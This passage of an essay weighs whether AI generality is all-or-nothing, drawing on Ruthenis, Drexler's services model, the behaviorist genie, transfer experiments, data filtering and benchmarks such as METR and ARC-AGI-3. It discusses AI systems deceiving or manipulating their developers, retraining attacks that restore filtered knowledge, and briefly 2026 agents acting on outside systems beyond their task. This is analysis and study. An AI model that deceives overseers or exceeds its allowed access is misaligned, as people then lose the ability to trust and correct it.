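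The critic who sees a threshold on a gradual trend asks why the first AGI should be so dangerous, since nearly all humans have the planner, according to Ruthenis, and they can't take over the world. If the jump ended at or below human level, developers would have time to learn. Ruthenis sees no reason for it to end there. Humans are limited by the size of their brains and by instincts they can't rewrite, and developers who saw nothing unusual would keep training past that level. The critic suggests increasing an AI's resources very slowly. Ruthenis thinks this could work in principle but would want to stop at or below the level of an average person, since he expects even a slightly superhuman system to be dangerous and very good at deceiving people. The critic doubts that such a system could clearly defeat humanity, because developers might not have enough computing power to run vast numbers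 of copies.

They agree on some precautions. Researchers could develop tests for general intelligence, avoid designs that let a system reprogram itself while it runs, and make the world harder to attack. Ruthenis would also like tools that detect the planner as it forms, so that developers could stop training immediately and study a weak AGI. He doesn't think alignment is hopeless, and leans toward thinking humanity has a better than even chance of surviving.

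In a sequel, *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023), he considers the objection that experiments on real AI systems have been more encouraging than his theory. He thinks the two are compatible because they are about different kinds of system. The encouraging arguments may be right about today's language models, but he takes this as a sign that language models aren't general intelligences, not that general intelligences will be safe.

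Even so, "nearly no data" is hard to justify. People have found that they can get a great deal of useful work from systems that follow instructions far better than any animal does. They might have found instead that a system has to be as wilful as a chimpanzee before it can be as useful as a language model. This is evidence about how much independent pursuit of goals a given level of ability requires, and it is relevant to AGI unless the rules change completely at the threshold. Ruthenis thinks they do, but dismissing the evidence for that reason relies on the thesis in dispute.

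Even if the thesis were true, it would not make trial and error useless either. The engineers who had to choose between two safety methods went wrong because they counted all mistakes together. If they had counted the planner's mistakes separately, they would have seen that one method corrected 90% of them, even while the planner made only 2% of the decisions, and they could have kept both methods. But they would have needed to know which mistakes were the planner's, and Ruthenis says this takes far better tools for examining the inside of a network than anyone had when he wrote.

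## Whether an agent can be general in some domains and incapable in others

An agent that is superb at engineering but has no understanding of people might be very useful to build. It could design a power station but would not know how to trick the staff who run it. It would be a partially general agent with a deliberate gap. Whether anyone could build one depends on how much engineering has in common with understanding people.

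### The distance between domains

We can take a natural design for a system that does one thing and ask how much of it would have to change before the system could do another. Sometimes almost nothing would. Imagine an AI designed to drive blue cars but not red ones. Steering, braking and judging gaps in traffic are the same for both, so a system that drives blue cars well can very nearly drive red ones already. Its designers would have to add a part that blocks red cars, and if that part broke, the system would drive them. This is true even though red and blue cars never make exactly the same journeys, because a system that can drive any blue car has to cope with roads and weather that nobody listed in advance, and red cars are driven in the same conditions.

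A program can play tic-tac-toe well by checking every possible game, so the claim at the other extreme, that playing it well requires everything that makes humans intelligent, is false. Some people made similar predictions about Go, which AlphaGo proved wrong.

People seriously disagree about cases in between, such as whether an AI that only answers questions is close to one that acts, or whether an expert in materials must also be an expert in psychology. Their answers depend on how far they think the hard problems in different fields break down into the same sub-problems, and whether they think a general method is the most efficient way to solve those sub-problems. Fields can share sub-problems even when a general method isn't the most efficient way to solve them. Chess and Go both require looking ahead, but IBM still found it worthwhile to build a machine for chess alone.

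Domains that seem unrelated may draw on the same abilities. Sailing a ship and forging a blade both involve dividing a long task into stages and correcting movements as they happen, and people may use the same parts of the brain for both. The two would have seemed unrelated to an ancient Greek, who knew nothing about the brain. A machine, however, might do the two jobs in quite different ways.

### The case that engineering and deception go together

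In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis argues that general intelligence is all or nothing and has no domains to specialise in. He thinks an AI that can invent nanotechnology but can't plot is as impossible as one that can drive only red cars. He doesn't count even mathematics as a single domain, because the objects in its branches behave in drastically different ways. To invent a new branch, a system has to form unfamiliar concepts and work out how to use them. He says a system needs this ability to be much use as a mathematician, and that any system with it has the basic machinery for inventing deception.

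Ruthenis accepts that developers could remove deception from a system with a fixed stock of skills by finding and erasing the part of the network that handles it. But a system that can create new skills could create a substitute. Developers could prevent this by removing its ability to create skills, but then it would no longer be general.

The weak point in Ruthenis's argument is the step from having the machinery to being able to deceive. To mislead a night watchman, a system has to know that there is a watchman, what he can see and what he will conclude from it. A system that had learned only from axioms and proofs would know none of this. Ruthenis says that engineering takes knowledge of the physical world as well as the ability to learn, and the same must be true of deception. So his argument shows at most that a brilliant mathematical system could learn to deceive if it had enough evidence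 about people.

Ruthenis's critic cfoster0 points out that people once thought logic, planning, strategic games, language and art all required some core of generality, but engineers have repeatedly managed to separate such abilities from the rest. cfoster0 therefore doubts that a sharp threshold will prevent us from getting the abilities we want safely. Ruthenis could reply that the ability to do mathematics is easier to separate than the ability to invent a new kind of mathematics. This reply would make his claim harder to refute, but would also limit it to systems that do highly original work.

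### General intelligence as a collection of services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes a way to have general intelligence without a general agent, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a letter or designing an aircraft. On his account, general intelligence is an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and developing them can itself be a service. If a hospital wanted software to schedule its operating theatres, some AI systems would discuss what the hospital needs, others would design and train the software, and others would test it and try to break it. Together these systems could produce software for almost any purpose, including software agents, but the hospital's scheduler would only schedule. In a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler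 explained that he replaced the "general" of AGI with "comprehensive" because people hear "AGI" and think of an agent.

His argument depends on separating learning from competence. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly and an expert intelligent because of what she can already do. If a drug stopped a brilliant scientist from forming new long-term memories, she could still solve hard problems. People normally learn and perform with the same brain, but software developers routinely separate the two. They can pool the experience of thousands of copies of a program, train an improved version centrally, and release it in a form that no longer learns.

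In this scheme, a system that designs aircraft could have no knowledge of people, because it is one component among many. The collection as a whole would not have this gap, because it would include services for holding conversations and predicting what people will approve of. If someone wrote a script that passed messages between the aircraft designer and the service that predicts approval, the pair could make plans that took people's reactions into account.

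Drexler thinks a safe system can be knowledgeable. A translator, for example, does better work if it knows a great deal about the world, but it can use all this knowledge just to translate.

He later reviewed his predictions in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model can translate, summarise, hold conversations and write code. He had also argued that combining so many functions in one agent would be more complicated than keeping them separate, and he concedes that language models undercut this argument "significantly (but not decisively)". He adds that developers still adapt these models to particular jobs, and that starting from a general model makes this easier. But a model adapted to one job may still have most of its other abilities, which would make it more like a driver told to avoid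 red cars than a program that can only play tic-tac-toe.

### An engineer that avoids modelling minds

Yudkowsky has proposed an agent that is deliberately limited in its ability to model minds. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a "genie", meaning an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user, that is not allowed to model minds in more detail than a list of approved models allows. The name refers to the behaviorist psychologists of B. F. Skinner's time, who avoided discussing what goes on inside the mind. Such a genie could still be extremely good at understanding materials and machines. Without a detailed model of its programmers, it would find them hard to manipulate. It also couldn't simulate a person so accurately that the simulation was itself conscious.

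The genie would be allowed some knowledge of people. London's Millennium Bridge closed soon after it opened in 2000 because pedestrians fell into step with its swaying and made it worse. An engineer could have predicted this with a model of how people walk, without knowing anything about their hopes or beliefs.

One way to build the genie is to let it learn freely but have it detect when a problem starts to involve minds and switch to an approved model. Catching every such case would be hard, because it would include models of things that people merely influence, and even the price of steel and the wear on a staircase depend on what people decide to do. The other way is to build an AI that doesn't improve itself and whose algorithms its designers understand, and have people approve each new subject before the AI begins it. In Arbital's example, such a system tries to open a new subject involving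 people once a second, which would give its supervisors 86,400 requests a day.

The proposal also makes the genie less useful, because a genie that can't study minds can't help much with psychology or with working out what its users value and what they mean by their commands. A commenter on the page doubts that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety. The commenter also thinks that if an AI becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people, something is deeply wrong with it that will cause trouble in other ways. This is a good reason not to rely only on the gap in ability for safety, but it doesn't show that an agent couldn't have such a gap.

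The three proposals make different assumptions about the sub-problems that domains share:

| View | What it must assume | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ruthenis | All original work depends on one hard sub-problem, forming new concepts and planning with them, and a system that solves it is close to every other ability | A system that does original work in one field but can't learn another, even with good evidence |
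| Drexler's services | Separate systems can solve the shared sub-problems and pass on their answers, at little extra cost | Single general systems that are much cheaper or better than any combination of specialised ones |
| Behaviorist genie | Engineering needs only simple models of people, and a machine or a supervisor can tell when a model stops being simple | Ordinary engineering problems that can't be solved without detailed models of minds |

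### What training in one subject does for others

If two subjects share many sub-problems, practice in one should improve performance in the other. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 publicly available language models trained to reason. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had not made comparable gains in other subjects.

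These models differed in many ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They took one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and trained copies of it on the same mathematical problems by different methods. One copy learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model. Another learned by reinforcement, producing its own solutions and receiving a reward when the final answer was right. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

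| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

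Both copies became much better at mathematics, but the imitator became worse at programming, medicine, conversation and following instructions. The distance between mathematics and conversation can't explain this difference, because both copies studied the same problems. Huan and colleagues suggest that imitation disturbs more of what a model already knows. When they compared each network's internal activity before and after training, the average shift on mathematical tasks was 19.2 for the imitator and 8.5 for the other copy. But on tasks that need little reasoning, where the imitator's performance fell most, the shifts were nearly the same, at 38.2 and 36.9, so the disturbance is at best part of the explanation.

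The transferability index also makes transfer look larger than it is. It divides a model's average relative gain on other tests by its average relative gain in mathematics, then multiplies by 100. A test with a very low starting score can dominate the average for the other tests. Planning scores rose about sixfold, possibly because the untrained model often failed to answer in the required form. A third copy, trained to imitate shorter solutions, got worse at programming and medicine but still scored 741.5 on the index for reasoning tasks, almost entirely because of planning. The copy trained by reinforcement scored 29.3 on the index for tasks that need little reasoning, but only about 5 when the conversation test is excluded. It improved modestly on most of the remaining tests and did not get seriously worse on any.

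In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects, then tested it on all four. The logic problems were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
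|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

These gains do not behave like a distance between subjects, because they differ by direction. Training on knights-and-knaves logic puzzles raised the mathematics score by 94% as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics raised the logic score by only 12% as much as training on logic did. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics before the experiment and on much less material about logic puzzles. If so, training on almost anything may have helped it use mathematics it had already learned. The results would then reflect the model's earlier training more than what the subjects have in common.

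The order of training mattered too. Compared with a model trained only on science, a model trained on science and then mathematics scored 12.9 points lower in science, while one trained on mathematics first scored 2.5 points higher. Training on one subject can therefore improve or harm the same network's performance in the other.

Other experiments fit the idea that training often brings out existing abilities. According to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on ordinary chat prompts, with another model scoring the answers, improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics itself. Performance on open-ended requests improved only when a model scored the answers, and it improved more when the prompts were more open-ended. *InsightEmb* (2026) reports a more surprising transfer, in a model that retrieves useful rules of thumb. Training it on simulated household tasks made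 it better at finding the right rule for problems in number theory, geometry, probability and algebra. Housework and mathematics may share the sub-problem of matching a situation to a relevant rule, though it is a small part of either.

These experiments don't show how far apart engineering and understanding people are as domains. The language models had already been trained on enormous collections of human writing, which covered nearly every subject.

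### Why correlated scores don't show a shared mechanism

Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others. He explained much of the variation with a single statistical factor, which he called g. If AI systems that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at everything else, we might conclude that a single mechanism in each system produces all these abilities.

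This doesn't follow, because a correlation describes a group. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, stresses that the average correlation between tests depends on both the tests and the population taking them. Suppose three companies each sell a box containing a chess program and a separate translation program, and the more a company spends, the better both its programs are.

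| Company's budget | Chess score | Translation score |
|---|---|---|
| £1 million | 40 | 30 |
| £2 million | 60 | 50 |
| £3 million | 80 | 70 |

A chess program and a translation program can have perfectly correlated performance even if they share nothing except a source of money. Anyone could delete the translation program without affecting the chess program. Language models might show the same pattern of correlated abilities if developers with more computing power trained their models more in everything.

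If every person has the general planner that Ruthenis describes, it could be essential to all human achievements and still explain none of the differences between people's scores. Similarly, every working car has an engine, so having an engine explains none of the differences between cars' lap times.

Changing the population can change the correlation as well. When Spearman divided his subjects by ability, the average correlation between tests was 0.78 in the less able group and 0.47 in the more able group. Later psychologists suggested that the more able group varied less, or found the problems too easy to need much thought. Hernández-Orallo looked for the same effect in the programs entered for a 2015 video game competition and in simple programs acting in small artificial worlds. In both cases, the correlations were no weaker among the more able programs, but he found no clear evidence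 that they were stronger.

In Huan and colleagues' experiment, mathematics scores and instruction-following scores had a correlation of about −0.3 across the original model and its three trained copies, because imitation improved mathematics and damaged instruction following. Four closely related models are far too few to support a general conclusion, but they show that, depending on how developers train a model, two abilities can improve together or one can improve while the other gets worse.

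To find out whether an agent can lack just one ability, researchers have to remove something from a system and see what else it loses. They couldn't learn this from correlations, even if they measured them perfectly.

### Leaving knowledge out

Developers usually try to remove an unwanted ability after they have trained a model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a warning from other researchers that further training of this kind rarely changes the underlying ability. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" that blocks the ability, and a little more training brings the ability back.

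Researchers tried leaving biology that could be relevant to weapons out of a model's training data from the start. They measured the model's grasp of the subject with a public multiple-choice test of related but harmless knowledge. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The strictest filter discarded every training document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder filter passed the suspicious documents from the final stage to a small classifier, which kept those it judged harmless.

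Researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models trained on filtered data knew much less of the biology the filter targeted than a model trained on unfiltered data, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. So a broadly trained model can lack knowledge in one area without obvious damage to its abilities in others.

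The missing knowledge was also fairly hard to restore by retraining. Earlier safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps of hostile retraining, but the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Those tokens amount to less than a thousandth of the models' original training text, so an attacker with more text and computing power might succeed.

Putting the missing information in the prompt was much easier. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could use facts it had never learned if the prompt supplied them, as a search tool might. Adding another safeguard helped, but none of their defences withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplying the information. The models lacked certain facts about biology but could still understand and reason with them when given them.

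### Missing knowledge and missing ability to learn

An agent can lack knowledge of a domain or lack the ability to learn about it. Someone who has never heard of chess doesn't know how a knight moves but can learn it in a minute, whereas Deep Blue knew nothing about people and could never have learned. *Deep Ignorance* created a gap in knowledge, but Ruthenis's argument is about the ability to learn. He could accept every result in the paper and still maintain that a general agent can learn about anything for which it has evidence.

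Richens and colleagues' theorem allows an agent to know, for example, the north of a town and nothing about the south. It doesn't establish whether the agent could learn its way around the south if someone took it there.

Learning can be specialised, as it is in Clark's nutcracker. But no one has demonstrated a system that learns freely about machines, materials and other unfamiliar subjects but can't learn about people even when it has plenty of evidence. The behaviorist genie would have to be such a system. Filtering psychology out of a model's training data wouldn't be enough, because the model could still read about it in its prompt.

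Filtering out information about people would also be much harder than filtering out one part of biology. The strict filter removed about one document in twelve to hide a small subject, whereas nearly everything written reveals something about its author or readers. Even engineering manuals explain what users tend to do wrong. Developers could train on physics simulations instead, but the resulting system might not be able to discuss its designs with anyone.

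An agent that does engineering but knows little about people is easiest to build as a fixed component with a well-defined job, no memory between jobs and no access to the web. It would stay ignorant about people because it would have no way to learn about them. But an agent investigating why a new bridge sways has to be able to gather surprising evidence and learn from it. Some of that evidence will be about the people on the bridge, and the more of it the agent can use, the harder it will be to keep the agent ignorant about people.

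## What current AI systems show

An AI that can do engineering but knows nothing about people is still hypothetical, but the AI agents of 2025 and 2026 also have large gaps in their abilities. Most are language models with tools and memory. These agents can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a typical person needs, but they can also spend six days on a research project without recognizing that they should abandon a failed approach.

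### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It lists ten abilities, each worth ten points, based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of research on human mental tests. Anyone can mark a system by hand, using questions such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread.

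| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning (solving new kinds of problem) | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge without inventing things | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

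GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability and higher on seven, so on this list it is more general however we weight the abilities. The totals are harder to interpret. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an ordinary average lets exceptional strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. Other ways of averaging the same ten scores give very different results:

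| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 27% | 57% |
| Average the square roots, then square the result | 15% | 49% |
| Geometric mean (tenth root of the product) | 0% | 0% |

The geometric mean is zero whenever any score is zero, so it would also give zero to a brilliant deaf person who scored zero for hearing. The square-root method penalises gaps less severely. It lowers GPT-4's score, which includes four zeros, by more than two fifths, and GPT-5's, which includes one, by about a seventh.

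GPT-5 scores zero on storing new memories, such as a story to recall after a delay or a user's preference to follow from then on. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent. Drexler's imaginary scientist, who can't form new long-term memories, would also score zero. She can still solve hard problems, but she can't master a field that takes months to learn. Reynolds says many models "fake persistence" with very long prompts or by looking things up. Whether this is fake depends on whether a system's notes count as part of the agent.

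A model's generality score also depends on which abilities are counted. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure only mental abilities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* draws on the same psychological theory but gives half of its generality score to the senses and movement, so a model with perfect marks for thinking and none for the rest would score 0.5. Other systems have some of the skills such a model would lack. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate.

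Developers have released several generations of models since GPT-5, and the newest are hard to rank. In November 2026, PYMNTS reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Later that month, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on a site where people vote between anonymous models, put Gemini 4 Carbon first overall and Claude Fable 5.2 eighth, but for building web pages it put Claude Fable 5.2 first and Gemini 4 Carbon fourth. Each model leads on some measures, so neither is simply more general than the other.

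### The length of tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that agents can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs, regardless of how long the agent takes. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. METR runs each model about eight times on each task, times people on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. We can write the curve as

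$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}$$

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve.

METR also reports an 80% horizon, because two agents with the same 50% horizon can be very different. Suppose that horizon is two hours for both. If the slope b is 2, the agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. If b is 0.5, it reaches 80% only on tasks of 7.5 minutes or less, but it completes a third of the eight-hour tasks. By Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure, the first agent is more general, because it can do nearly everything up to a certain length, while the second often fails even on much shorter tasks.

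*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks, and the results generally fell within the earlier margins of error. In May 2026 METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The longest of its original tasks took people about 16 hours, so METR has no harder tasks with which to find the limit of an agent that completes half of the longest ones.

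These horizons describe work with software. Because AI abilities vary greatly between types of task, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, though with less reliable data. An agent has a separate horizon for each type of task, so one that can do a day's programming might fail at a ten-minute job on an unfamiliar website.

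A time horizon also differs from the goal depth n in Richens and colleagues' theorem, because a 16-hour task may have three sub-goals or three hundred. The horizon describes average success over a set of tasks, while the theorem requires some success on every goal up to depth n. A long horizon therefore doesn't prove that an agent contains an accurate model of its environment.

### Learning unfamiliar games

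Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has built a series of tests around that idea. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the third version, a collection of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

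The designers avoided words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed from one another, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate programs.

A player's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. For a level that a typical successful human finishes in h actions and the player finishes in a actions, the score is

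$$S=\left(\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)\right)^2$$

In a five-level game, later levels count more, with weights of 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. The total score can't exceed the combined weight of the levels the player completed. An agent that finishes every level in twice as many actions as a person scores 25%. An agent that matches people on the first three levels and fails the last two scores 40%. The second agent solved less of the game but got a higher score, so this measure also mixes range with skill.

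| Date | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. The score at release was very low. An agent could get 0.50% by matching people on the first level of about one game in thirteen and scoring nothing on anything else.

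According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when run at its maximum reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter. The baseline is demanding because it counts only people who finished the level. The common claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than those used to test Astra. If that is right, Astra outperforms the average person even with the standard harness.

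Astra needed less experience than people but cost far more. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's definition takes account of experience but not running costs, so the low number of actions is the relevant measure by that standard.

Prior training matters too, and it is harder to check. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 believe that developers, deliberately or not, trained models on large numbers of puzzles like those in the first two versions. While solving one such puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' number code for colours, which its prompt hadn't mentioned. A developer could likewise generate imitations of the games. The designers deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, which makes imitation harder, but we can't tell from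 the score alone how much of Astra's skill came from practice on similar games.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games are small, their rules never change, and each level has a definite end. Someone learning a new job has none of these advantages.

### Whether the harness is part of the agent

Astra's two scores differ by 37 points, although the model is the same. The standard harness is identical for every company's models and requires the model to choose which notes to keep as it plays. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations before they overflow.

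OpenAI had already complained in July about the official harness, which discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

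ARC Prize tested Astra with different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. With reasoning switched off, there should be little reasoning to preserve, so much of the adapter's benefit may come from how it manages the record of the game. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many reports did, including its own, because the harnesses were different. The fairer comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%.

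We shouldn't exclude a harness from the agent just because it is separate from the network. We wouldn't exclude the updates that let a driver and a navigation device avoid a closed bridge. Human testers could also use their memories while playing, and we wouldn't count that as outside help.

Some harnesses contain outside help. In one variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built after studying a few of the public games. In another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The researchers had supplied a strategy that happened to suit the TR87 variant, so the 97.1% partly measures the researchers' intelligence.

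A reasonable rule is to count as part of the agent whatever it takes unchanged from one task to the next, and to exclude whatever people add for a particular task. OpenAI uses the adapter's main features in ChatGPT and in its coding tool Codex, so by this rule they belong to the agent. The 99.9% score then measures something close to the agent customers use, while the 62.7% score measures how well the model does with only the notes it chooses to keep. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under that restriction, and it now publishes both scores.

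Tools that an agent makes for itself should also count. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs, Astra built separate tools for each game. In a maze with guards that no one had told it about, it started with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened on the screen.

### Research without a right answer

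Research has no equivalent of winning a game, so researchers have to judge for themselves whether they have answered the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can do this by giving them the central questions of two unpublished papers. The questions were how to control the personas that language models adopt, and how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it can handle. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

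Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful processors. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People had to fix one bug in the harness, and also extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing, but the agents did all the engineering the research required. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors.

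Both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In the second project, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signals would. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap". In the first project, the agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. It used just over a third of its model budget, and the other agent used about 40%.

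The agents could recognise many of their own mistakes. Each had a reviewer, another copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. The reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they kept the same basic approach. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, this looks partly like low goal-directedness, since the agents left money, time and criticism unused. But recognising a bad approach is easier than thinking of a better one, and Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgement.

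This was a matter of feedback as well as length. RE-Bench, which supplies some of METR's tasks, scores each attempt automatically, so an agent can check its score and try again. *ARC-AGI-3* says that reasoning models can automate work in areas where they know enough and can get exact feedback on whether they are right. The research questions offered no such feedback. An agent with a long horizon on automatically scored tasks may therefore have a much shorter one on work that nobody can score until it is finished.

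Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and each had already answered the question in another way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness and saw almost all of the same failures. They did not test GPT-6 Astra, which came out later.

No significant cheating was found in the agents' results. In other 2026 tests, however, agents acted on outside computer systems to serve their assigned goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new evaluation based on one such incident.

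### Ruthenis's claims about language models

In 2023 Ruthenis wrote in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* that language models had a lot of "crystallized intelligence", meaning stored knowledge and methods, but "zero fluid intelligence". He thought their ideas were stale and less creative than even an average person's. As evidence, he noted that they had produced no scientific breakthroughs.

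Ruthenis's claim holds up fairly well for the models of that time. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 no points for on-the-spot reasoning, the ability on their list closest to fluid intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026, language models that answered without first reasoning at length still did badly on the 2019 puzzles. It also reports that making models larger did not by itself solve the problem, as Ruthenis expected.

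The claim does not hold for later systems. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 say that AI systems began to show some fluid intelligence when OpenAI's o1 and o3 learned to reason before answering. Astra went much further. In one game it invented its own shorthand for the objects and their movements, and used it to write multi-step plans. This looks like planning with newly formed concepts, which Ruthenis says requires a general planner.

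The mathematical results of 2026 may be stronger evidence, but OpenAI is the source for most of what follows. It says that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers, and helped solve long-standing open problems. It also says that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that in any network of points and lines that stays connected when any one line is removed, we can choose loops so that each line belongs to exactly two of them. In a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces work, because every edge borders two faces. A correct proof for all such networks would be an important discovery. OpenAI's announcement isn't independent confirmation, so the argument here can rely on the proof only if other mathematicians have checked it.

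If the proof is correct, it counts against Ruthenis's claim that an AI research assistant would either contribute nothing new or be a general intelligence, with "nothing in-between". OpenAI credits the proof to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the same model failed in much the same way as Claude when Kirgis and colleagues gave it a research project in AI. The model appears to be able to do original work where there is a definite standard of proof but to do poorly where it has to decide for itself what would count as an answer, which is how a partially general agent would behave.

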